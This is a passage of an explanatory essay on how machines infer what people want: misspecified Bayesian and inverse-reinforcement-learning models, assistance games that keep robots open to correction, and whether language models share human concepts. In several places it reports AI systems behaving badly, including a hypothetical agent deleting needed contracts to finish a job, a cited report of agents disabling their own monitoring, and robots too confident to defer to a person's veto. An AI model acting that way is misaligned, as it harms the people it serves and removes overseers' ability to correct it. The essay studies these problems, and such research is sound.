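Here p(x) is the true probability of an outcome, q(x) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version of the result for very large families of hypotheses. The intuition they give is that, with enough data, the likelihood is highest near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, and the posterior follows the likelihood.

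In the pointing example, going to the indicated place is actually rewarded 80% of the time. The divergence from this true rate is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044, for "place", and about 0.193 for "the gesture means nothing". The gap is 0.1483 per trial, or 14.83 over 100 trials, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^14.83, or about 2.8 million, in favor of "place". The learner's confidence therefore depends on how much better "place" predicts than its only rival, not on whether "place" is true.

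Sometimes the learner never settles on a hypothesis. If the toys changed places at random on about 27% of trials, the two hypotheses would be equally far from the truth, and the odds would drift back and forth indefinitely. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) later gave conditions under which it settles on a single hypothesis even if the model is false.

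### Twenty failures where ten were expected

The learner in the example could have noticed that something was wrong. If "place" were true, it should have failed about 10 times in 100, with a standard deviation of 3. It failed 20 times, which is more than three standard deviations too many and would happen by chance in only about one in 500 such runs. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this problem because it only compares the hypotheses with each other, and "the gesture means nothing" predicted 50 failures, an even worse fit. Someone also has to check whether the winning hypothesis fits the data.

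This check works only for some rates of swapping.

| Swaps in 100 trials | Hypothesis the learner ends up favouring | Failures it predicts | Failures that occur | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Place | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | Place | 10 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 30 | The gesture means nothing | 50 | 30 | 4 |
| 50 | The gesture means nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 |

With either 10 swaps or 50, a false hypothesis predicts the number of failures exactly. The warning would also disappear if the learner estimated the gesture's reliability instead of assuming it is 0.9. The estimate would be about 0.8, which predicts 20 failures.

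Another clue is that every failure happened when the toys moved. If 20 failures were scattered at random over 100 trials, the chance that they would all fall on the 20 swaps is about one in 5 × 10^20. But a learner can't find this pattern if it records only which side the person pointed to and whether a treat followed, and not the swaps. A poor conceptual background can therefore prevent a learner from detecting the faults in that background.

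### Wrong about how people act

Reward learning can go wrong in this way even if the true goal is on the learner's list of possible goals. Each hypothesis combines a goal with assumptions about how people pursue it, so if those assumptions are wrong, every hypothesis is wrong, including the one with the true goal.

In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A program tries to infer from her behaviour how much she cares about finishing. It assumes that she acts in her own best interest apart from some random error, so if she cared, she would have done the work on the first day. After six days of waiting, the program assigns a very high probability to her not caring. When she does the work on the last day, it attributes her behaviour mostly to randomness and returns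 roughly to its original estimate. It has learned almost nothing about how much she cares, even though she cared enough to meet the deadline. A second program, which allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Wrong assumptions about what a person knows cause similar errors. Suppose someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. A program that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a program that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps resetting their password likes doing so.

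Steinhardt and Evans also explain why accurate prediction is a poor safeguard. Suppose a person does something boring for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A program that represents the plan but gets a few details wrong may do worse. The first program's error becomes obvious when a short cut to the goal appears, because it will predict that the person carries on with the boring task. A closer look at how the person works would often reveal the goal, but a training process that rewards only overall accuracy may give such details little weight.

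People quite easily make allowances for one another's mistakes. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared people's guesses about an agent's goal with those of several programs. In one task, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it had spelled "paer", people thought it was aiming for "pear" and had misspelled it. The standard model, which assumes that agents plan perfectly but sometimes slip when they act, gave more probability to "reap", because "paer" is fewer moves from "reap" than from "pear".

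In the other task, an agent had to collect one of three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. It used up a key on the first door to the red gem and so could never open the second. As soon as it opened the first door, people recognised that it wanted the red gem. The standard model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

The true goal was on the list in both cases, but the standard model missed it because it couldn't represent someone pursuing a goal incompetently. Alanqary and colleagues' full model allowed for mistaken plans and actions and, in the spelling task, mistaken goals. Its inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in the gem task and 0.86 in the spelling task. Simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake, including misplaced actions in the gem task. The researchers also had to decide in advance which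 mistakes to include. Their program treats a misspelling as a random rearrangement of the right letters, and would presumably work less well for an agent that believed "pear" was spelled "pare" and never corrected it.

Knowing the type of mistake a person makes can matter more than how irrational they are. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases and had a program infer what they wanted. Wrongly assuming that people were noisily rational harmed the program's inferences far more than the differences between biases did. One short-sighted simulated person took a nearby reward without considering a distant one. A program that assumed noisy rationality concluded that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one.

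### How wrong is too wrong?

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goal. Two groups have studied this mathematically and reached rather different conclusions.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a learner can infer a reward very far from a person's true one even when the person behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes. They can construct a hypothetical person for whom this happens from any set of demonstrations in which people choose from a continuous range of actions. However, this person has to depart from the learner's model at precisely the actions in the data, which real people are unlikely to do.

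Improving a learner's model of a person tightens the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be, provided that both the person and the model satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if making chocolate more rewarding has already moved a person away from vanilla, making chocolate even more rewarding won't move them back. When both satisfy the condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the divergence between the person and the model.

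Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated biases and on a video game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The ten players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and used it as the "true" human. As they moved the learner's model of the human closer to this program, the learner's estimate of the goal steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the only unknown in the goal was the landing pad's horizontal position, and inferring what somebody wants from their life involves many more unknowns.

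Skalse and Abate (2022) are more pessimistic in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They asked how each standard model of people can be wrong and still guarantee that the inferred reward recommends the right behaviour. Any error removes this guarantee if the model assumes people always act optimally, but a model that assumes noisy rationality can be wrong in many ways, as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one. The woman who sets her alarm every evening and sleeps through it breaks this condition if she really wants to get up.

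None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward because it comes later. The 2022 result covered only whether the inferred reward was exactly right, so a small error might still have done little harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all ways of behaving identically. However small the error in the discount rate, the standard models can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5, and two rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. The same is true of small errors about how actions change the world.

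To see how a tiny error can do so much damage, suppose a reward function gives 990 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 on the next step. If a person values next-step rewards at 0.99 of immediate ones, the loss counts as 990 now and cancels the gain. A learner that assumes 0.99 can't tell from behaviour whether the reward function includes this gain and loss, and under its assumption the answer makes no difference. But if the person's true figure is 0.98, the loss counts as only 980, and entering the room has a net value of 10. If the gain and loss were a thousand times larger, entering the room would be worth 10,000, which might outweigh everything else.

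Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, which is seldom true, and for using an error measure that can make opposite rewards look close together. Both criticisms are fair. But Skalse and Abate's results concern guarantees over a very wide range of possible rewards, including strange ones like the one in the room example above. They don't show that a typical learner with a slightly wrong discount rate makes large errors.

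Much of the disagreement arises from differences in how many rewards the learner considers. Skalse and Abate note in their earlier paper that if a reward can attach to only one event, a wrong discount rate may do no harm. Hong and colleagues' spacecraft learner also considered only a narrow set of rewards. A short list of sensible goals protects a learner from small errors about people, but is also more likely to omit the true goal. For narrow tasks, a list may be both short and complete. For human preferences in general, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate misspecification.

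### Machines that stay open to correction

A machine that is bound to be wrong about some things should perhaps let people correct it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this idea into the assistance game, which they introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In the game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the person wants and the person a reason to teach it.

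Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let the person stop it. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of having a value of 10 to the person and a 40% chance of having a value of −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the person sees the plan first, vetoes it if it is harmful and allows it otherwise, the expected value rises to 6, because a vetoed plan has a value of 0.

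This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot were as sure as the learner in the pointing example, giving the person a chance to veto its action would be worth less than 0.000004, and almost any loss from waiting would outweigh that. An assistance game keeps a machine uncertain only about which of its candidate goals is the true one. If all of the candidates are wrong, the evidence can still make the machine nearly certain of one of them, and it then has little reason to defer to the person who could tell it that they are all wrong.

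A machine can become uncorrectable even when the true goal is among the goals it considers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will add one more, then the robot will add another. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

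An ordinary robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants the low shape must put a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could start with either block, so would put one at the side half the time. Seeing a block at the side therefore doubles the odds of the low shape. If the robot began with a probability of 0.25 for the low shape, that probability rises to 0.4, so the robot still favours the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot completes the tall shape by adding one at the side. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, a person who wants the low one can't get it by placing blocks.

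Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses actions partly to communicate. A person who wants the tall shape has a slight reason to put a block on top, because even the ordinary robot would interpret that correctly. So a block at the side must mean that the person wants the low shape. A robot that reasons this way gets the right answer after one move from any starting beliefs that give both shapes some probability.

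The method is also quick to compute. Assistance games are usually too hard to solve exactly, because the robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe. The robot can skip that planning here only because a person can signal any of the goals without giving anything up. Real people could also say "no" or take the block away, which the example leaves out.

Critics worry that a robot like this will misread people who aren't trying to teach it anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it will at least be more responsive to what people do. That is a good answer if the person wants one of the two shapes, but if they want a third shape that also starts with a block at the side, the robot will become certain of the low shape after a single move. In Topál's explanation of the A-not-B error, infants make a similar mistake when they take a hiding game as a lesson and go on to search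 in the wrong place. Neither group makes this comparison.

### When no goal makes sense of the person

Another approach is to have the machine check whether any of its hypotheses explains the person well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this by estimating both the goal and β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Most programs fix β in advance. If the person looks efficient under some goal, the estimated β is high and the robot learns as usual. If the person looks irrational under every goal the robot considers, β is low, which suggests that the person cares about something the robot can't represent.

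Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. When they were asked to keep the cup away from a laptop, a goal the robot could represent, it inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot could not represent, it had low confidence in every goal it considered, based on all 12 demonstrations together.

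The robot can also use the method while a person is correcting it. It compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the things the robot keeps track of. Suppose it keeps track only of the cup's distance from the table, and the person twists the arm to hold the cup upright. The twist is a very inefficient way to change that distance. A standard program changes its estimate of what the person wants anyway, and the arm starts to wobble. Bobu and colleagues' program barely changes its estimate. It still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright, but it avoids learning something false.

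The robot fails to detect a missing goal when the person's behavior also fits a goal it already has. Some of the people who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop. Given only one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred that the person was protecting the laptop. The pointing example has the same problem when the toys rarely swap places, because "place" explains nearly everything and the remaining failures look like noise.

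Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and expect it to get worse as robots consider more goals, since a long list will usually contain something that roughly fits. They propose collecting more varied behaviour. Each action may fit some goal on the list, but eventually no single goal will fit them all. This more or less worked in the experiment. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot's confidence was low, although it still rated the laptop goal as slightly more likely than the others. But the researchers chose the tasks, whereas a robot in someone's kitchen would have to find out for itself which situations would expose its mistake.

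### Leaving room for "none of these"

A learner could protect itself by reserving some probability for the possibility that its list of hypotheses is wrong. In the pointing example, it could add a third hypothesis, "something else is going on", under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With equal priors, 80 successes and 20 failures would make "something else" about eight times as probable as "place". An assistance robot that reasoned this way would still have a reason to wait for a veto, so the two approaches could offset some of each other's weaknesses.

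The extra hypothesis can't outcompete "place" if the toys swap on only 10 trials, because "place" then predicts the number of failures correctly. It also gives the learner no idea what to do instead. Skalse and Abate suggest combining observed behaviour with other kinds of evidence, and using planning methods that allow for an incorrect reward. A cautious planner might avoid drastic or irreversible actions, which would limit the harm from a missing goal without identifying that goal.

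If a robot can represent only distances from tables and laptops, asking the person what they want won't help, because the robot can't interpret an answer like "keep it away from me". An engineer can add the missing feature, distance from the person, by hand, which is how most research robots get new features. Or a robot may already have the concept from another source, such as training on human language.

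## Whether AI systems share the concepts needed to read people

Unlike the robot with the coffee cup, a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can explain what "keep it away from me" means, translate it and suggest why somebody might say it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many passages in which people say what they want or complain that somebody misunderstood them. They may therefore have the concepts that a dog or a simple robot lacks.

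An AI system can have the right concept and still act against what a person wants. Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to clear out a shared folder, and the agent deletes the signed contracts. The agent may have no concept of a document that people need to keep. It may have the concept, and be able to define it, but fail to apply it to this folder. Or it may recognise that the manager wants to keep the contracts and delete them anyway, because its training rewarded finishing the job. More human writing in the training data would help mainly in the first case.

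Some researchers think that training AI systems on human data gives them human concepts. Others think that people and machines can use the same words to mean different things. Some philosophers think shared concepts matter less than they seem to, since people live safely with dogs, which don't share all of our concepts.

### Why unlike minds might share concepts

The optimistic view rests partly on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will tend to learn certain concepts because of how the world is structured. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses trees as an example. An observer can learn a good deal about other trees by examining one, so even an alien that wanted to predict what happens on Earth would have a reason to group them together.

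The way children learn words offers some support for the idea that AI systems share human concepts. If a room contains 20 objects, a new word could refer to any of about a million groups of them. Hearing whether the word applies to one object rules out half of the remaining groups, so a child with nothing else to go on would have to ask about all 20. Children usually need only a few examples, so they must already expect words to pick out some groups and not others. But these expectations might come from human brains rather than from the world, in which case a machine wouldn't share them.

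Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if the hypothesis holds, most human concepts will translate fairly easily into those of an advanced AI. If it fails badly, the AI won't be able to represent an instruction like "do what I mean" as people understand it, so it can't reliably follow the instruction. Wentworth attributes this pessimistic view to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and gives it a probability of about 10 to 20%.

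Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised to find something like the concept of an electron inside an AI, but he expects its concepts about actions to differ more from ours, and concepts that depend on how the thinker's own mind works to differ most. For example, whether something is "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI may have nothing like effort. Yudkowsky puts human values in this last group, which seems right, since people care about pain, delight and having some control over their own future.

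A reader in the same discussion gave what seems to me the natural answer.

People's values are also facts about the world, and a system that predicts people will do better if it represents what they are trying to achieve. This applies to language models, because what people write depends on what they want. A model can better predict the next line of a complaint if it represents what annoyed the writer. It can also learn which explanations people find hard without feeling effort itself. The same reader saw little reason to expect an AI that represents human values to share them.

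The hypothesis remains hard to test. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) criticises the mathematical work on natural abstractions for using too few worked examples and connecting them only loosely to the mathematics.

### Whether networks come to agree

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. To compare two networks, a researcher might give one of them 1,000 photographs and the other their captions. For each photograph, the researcher finds the ten other photographs with the most similar representations, then does the same for its caption among the other captions. If the networks had nothing in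 common, the two sets of ten would have about 0.1 matching items on average. If they have three on average, the networks tend to treat the same things as similar.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenged this evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Similarity scores can rise just because networks are larger, or because researchers compare many layers and combine the results, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. Gröger and colleagues therefore compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling the items, which left only accidental similarity. After this correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with network size, but the overlap between neighbours kept rising. Larger networks were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

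Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that applying the correction to the best match among many layers can itself remove the trend. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge overall, but the agreement about neighbours has survived both rounds of criticism.

What the agreement means is less clear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations rather than shared content. Two networks could also agree with each other and still differ from people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore tests whether the factors thought to make models converge, such as size and competence,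 also make them more like human brain activity.

Even a close match with the brain would be an average over many items. A model could place "spoon" and "Tuesday" near the same concepts as people do but place "consent" near different ones, and the average would barely change.

### Giving a network the idea of a goal

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, tested how much a single concept can help a network learn. They trained two networks on simple pictures of a character, such as a girl, with two objects. Each character always preferred the same object, whatever the other one was, and the networks had to predict where the character would go. One network received a label such as "girl with goal cake", without being told what "goal" implied. The other had to infer the preference from the examples.

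The network with the label reached perfect accuracy after about 20 passes through the training data. The network without it reached about 82% after 100 passes. When the characters and their goals changed, the network with the label reached perfect accuracy almost immediately. The other started again at chance, but learned faster than it had the first time.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of the concept, because the label also names the object the character will choose. The network only had to learn that characters go to whatever the label names. A separate experiment on living and non-living things avoids some of this problem. One network first learned to tell them apart by whether they moved by themselves, then used that distinction to predict movements almost perfectly. A network that had to learn everything at once reached only 85% accuracy, even with several times as much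 data. But the researchers had still chosen the useful distinction for the first network.

Large models trained on text and images get no such help with this task, so they are a better test of whether human data supplies the concept. Treger and Ullman showed 200 adults and eight models a version of Woodward's experiment. In half the videos, a person or animal approached one of the objects, and in the other half, a pendulum knocked something like a ball towards it. The objects then swapped places, and the viewer had to predict the next movement.

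| Viewer | Expected the person or animal to go to the same object | Expected the ball to go to the same place | Difference in expecting the same object (person or animal minus ball) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% | 56 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 73 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 53 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 42 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 31 points |
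| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 points |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | −3 points |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | −5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | −12 points |

The last column, derived from the other two, shows whether a viewer treats people and balls differently. The four strongest models clearly do, and the other four don't. Claude Opus 4.6 usually predicted that even a person would return to the old place, but it predicted this much more often for a ball. It seems to have distinguished the two while also having a strong general bias toward places.

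This is good evidence that general training can give an AI system something like the concept of a goal. But the videos were simple cartoons, and working out what a customer wants is harder. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people, and up to 77.8% when a language model played the customer. The simulated customers volunteered everything the agent needed and never became really frustrated. Agents can fail such tasks without misunderstanding the customer, but tests in which one model interprets another will probably make models look better at reading people than they are.

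### The same words for different things

Wentworth is fairly hopeful about natural abstractions, but *The Pointers Problem* makes a strong case that human values are hard to learn. People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe directly, which statisticians call latent variables. A parent wants a child to be happy, and a smile is only evidence of that. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which is best. If one world contains a massacre that the pictures don't show, the person may rank it highly. If the person marks down only the worlds where news reports show mass graves, the AI may learn that people want massacres kept out of the news.

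People may care about things that don't exist, as when someone wants the ghosts in an old house to be at peace. An AI that adopts this person's picture of the world will be wrong about ghosts, but a more accurate picture will contain nothing that the wish refers to. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in an AI's model of it corresponds to a person's concepts. Wentworth doesn't discuss dogs, but a dog in the swap test has a small version of this problem, since it has to work out what in the room the gesture refers to.

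A model can predict how people use a word in familiar cases without sharing their meaning, because several meanings can fit those cases. Similarly, following a point to a toy that stays put is compatible with two readings of the gesture. Optimists can reply that language has largely solved the problem, and for a word like "butter" this is a good answer. If somebody asks for the butter, a capable model can identify which block they mean without a mathematical definition. But two speakers can agree on every use of "safe" they have ever come across and still disagree about whether a machine that nobody has built yet is safe.

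*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before they can align their values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in inverse reinforcement learning, ignoring differences in concepts can lead to systematic mistakes about values. Suppose a tourist who has never heard of cycle lanes walks along one. An observer who assumes that the tourist sees a cycle lane may conclude that the tourist doesn't care about cyclists. The observer need not conclude this if they consider that the tourist may see only a pavement.

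The 2023 paper proposes inferring a person's concepts and values together, which should reduce such errors. Doing so also gives the observer more explanations to choose between. With ten possible goals and ten possible ways of seeing the street, there are 100 combinations, and many will fit the same walk. Asking the tourist would help, as long as the question doesn't depend on a concept the tourist lacks.

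Exams written for people are a poor way to find out whether a model shares their concepts. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that such an exam is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. A teacher can usually assume that a student who can define a metaphor can also recognise one, but a model might define it correctly and then fail to recognise one in ways no student would.

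Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, found a similar split in chatbots from 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all correctly answered three direct questions about dignity. In four scenarios that only implied a threat to human values, the three systems had one clear success and two mixed results out of twelve. These chatbots are now old, and the number of prompts was very small. Still, the result shows how a system can define a concept but fail to apply it in situations where it matters.

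### How rational people look to a model

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on nearly 10,000 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. A standard definition of rational choice is choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, but people's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what people would choose, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 and with people's choices at only 0.61. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, it gave answers that were less rational and closer to what humans do.

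Liu and colleagues then had models infer people's preferences from 47 choices between sets of objects. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with those of human observers at 0.97. This is consistent with the earlier result because people also overestimate each other's rationality when they interpret behaviour. The model had learned how people expect others to behave, which differs from how people actually behave. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may contribute to this, since authors and editors remove many mistakes before a text becomes training data.

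Both optimists and pessimists can cite this result. A model that reads people as other people do shares human concepts in an important sense. But it will also repeat their mistakes, and a system that learns from a wrong model of people can become certain that someone has a goal they don't have. A model's agreement with human observers is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the person actually wanted.

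HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a guessing game in which somewhat newer models made a similar mistake. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and in the usual version the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who thinks the others will choose at random will expect an average of 50 and pick 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 will pick 22, and perfectly logical players would all pick 0. The models often lost because they overestimated how logically their opponents would play. They included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

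The evidence from 2026 is more complicated. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering make more rational choices, but this doesn't show what choices they expect people to make. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 predicted individual people's decisions from earlier conversations with a precision of at most 0.685 and 0.615, respectively. When the researchers pushed them hardest to behave like humans, the models showed strong biases in cases where people had shown none. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), GPT-5.2 also failed to reproduce where people first click on a screen.

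So current models probably still misjudge how people behave, but they no longer err only by treating people as too rational. When a prompt asks for human behaviour, they can also portray people as too irrational. None of these studies repeated both of Liu and colleagues' tasks on the newest models, which may do better.

A model can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choices between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt described the purchase as a treat rather than an ordinary purchase. People's choices shift in the same direction, and one theory of human choice says this is because a treat makes them care less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where the researchers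 could test this, both changes appeared in only 26% of combinations of model and prompt type, close to the 25% expected if each change were equally likely to go either way. The comparison depends on the theory being right about people, but it is a reason not to infer shared concepts from similar choices.

### Living with minds unlike ours

Some philosophers think developers should model AI on domestication. Dogs herd sheep, guide blind people and work with the police, following human rules without understanding their purpose or having any say in them. Children also begin by following rules they don't understand, but people raise them to question those rules eventually. On this view, machines differ from people in kind and won't grow up in this way, so developers should train them to behave reliably in particular roles, as people train working dogs, rather than try to give them a human sense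 of right and wrong.

The experiments with dogs give this argument some support. A dog may go to the wrong toy after a swap, or take a friendly gesture as an order, and still be a good companion for 15 years. But its mistakes do little harm partly because a dog can't do much and somebody is usually nearby. An AI agent with access to a company's files and bank accounts could do serious harm before anyone noticed a misunderstanding. The comparison therefore supports limiting what AI agents can do more than it supports ignoring how they understand instructions.

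LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. LaCroix treats alignment as a problem of coordinating agents who know different things. Simple signals are enough for simple aims, but complex aims need language because people can combine words to describe a goal as precisely as they like, including goals about distant places and times. Human children are LaCroix's example of intelligent agents whose values people manage to align, largely by talking to them.

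Dogs aren't a clear counterexample to LaCroix's argument that alignment requires language, since LaCroix accepts that simple communication works for simple values. A person can teach a dog to stay off the sofa, but not to stay off it only until the new cover arrives. The claim that language is strictly necessary is weaker, because a machine in a narrow role might behave well without any conversation. LaCroix's more modest claim, that language is highly valuable for alignment, is easier to accept. Language models have an advantage over dogs because a person can correct them in words and answer their clarifying questions. The correction works only if the words have roughly the same meaning for both sides.

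Pessimists about AI safety have often compared AI training to natural selection, which favoured genes that spread but produced people who use contraception. A newer argument, which appeared in AI safety discussions in 2026, is that training is more like selective breeding, because developers, like dog breeders, choose both the environment and the behaviour they reward. Developers also have a more precise tool in gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. Breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear. A dog's genes contain nothing like the concept of what people want from a companion, but gradient descent has produced models that can describe this concept in detail.

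That is an advantage in acquiring concepts, but it is weaker evidence of how a model will use them. Training a model on its answers, like breeding dogs to follow directions, can reward the right behaviour regardless of the understanding behind it. Even people who find the comparison encouraging concede that a superintelligent dog might not build a world that humans would want, because it might prefer ideal owners to the ones it has.

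### Knowing what somebody wants and doing it

Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree about natural abstractions, but neither expects current training methods to reliably make an AI pursue the goal its developers intend, even if the AI has a concept of that goal. Evidence that models understand people therefore doesn't settle whether they will act on that understanding.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' stated preferences with their choices in games. The stated preferences suggested more concern for others and for the environment than the choices did. This gap remained in the last round, when the models no longer had to plan ahead, so trouble with long-term planning can't fully explain it. The gap shows that a model's stated preferences are an unreliable guide to its actions. It isn't evidence that models have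 a different concept of generosity from people's, because people also behave less generously than they say they will.

In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission for something unintended, and said it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring"). An outside observer may be unable to tell whether an agent misunderstood an instruction or understood it and disregarded it.

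Researchers can sometimes examine an AI system's internal activity directly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a way to tell whether a bad move comes from a wrong belief about the situation, an inappropriate preference or a failure to act on either. The researchers had a language model make 3,194 moves in a simple grid world where they knew the best action at every step. They trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity, to recover what the model believed about its position before and after it reasoned. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate which positions it preferred.

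This approach applies the methods for inferring human goals to the model, so it has some of the same weaknesses. The estimated preferences depend on assumptions about how the model chooses, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. Both problems are easier to check in the grid world than in an office.

### Measurements that would decide

A good test of whether models read people correctly would compare their answers with what people wanted. Volunteers could privately write down exactly what they want and then give a short, ambiguous instruction. A model and another person would each guess what the volunteer meant. If training on human data gives a model human concepts, the model should be about as accurate as the other person and make similar mistakes. If it is equally accurate on average but fails on instructions that people find easy, it probably uses the same words for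 different concepts.

The instructions should include cases where two likely meanings call for different responses, as place and object do in the swap test. Researchers could also compare different kinds of concepts. If Yudkowsky's view is right, models will match people well on "electron", less well on "useful tool" and worst on "easy to understand" or "humiliating". An equally good match on all of them, including in unfamiliar situations, would be strong evidence against this view.

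To separate understanding from motivation, researchers could ask one copy of a model what an instruction means and have another copy carry it out. Suppose the first copy identifies the intended meaning in 95 of 100 cases, and the second acts on it in 80 of those 95. The five cases the first copy got wrong point to a problem with concepts or their application. The 15 cases where only the second copy failed need a different explanation. If these failures become more common when the second copy gets a larger reward for finishing quickly, motivation is a likely cause. If a brief reminder of the relevant concept prevents them, the second copy probably knew the concept but failed to apply it.

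The case for domestication implies instead that good training and firm limits can keep people safe even when an AI system's concepts don't match human ones. To test this, researchers could give the same jobs and restrictions to several models that differ in how well they understand people, count the harmful mistakes, and repeat the test with looser restrictions each time. If the models that understand people worst cause no more harm than the others, even with wide permissions, matching concepts matters little. If they are harmless only under tight restrictions, the comparison with dogs holds only for AI systems that people keep about as powerless as dogs.
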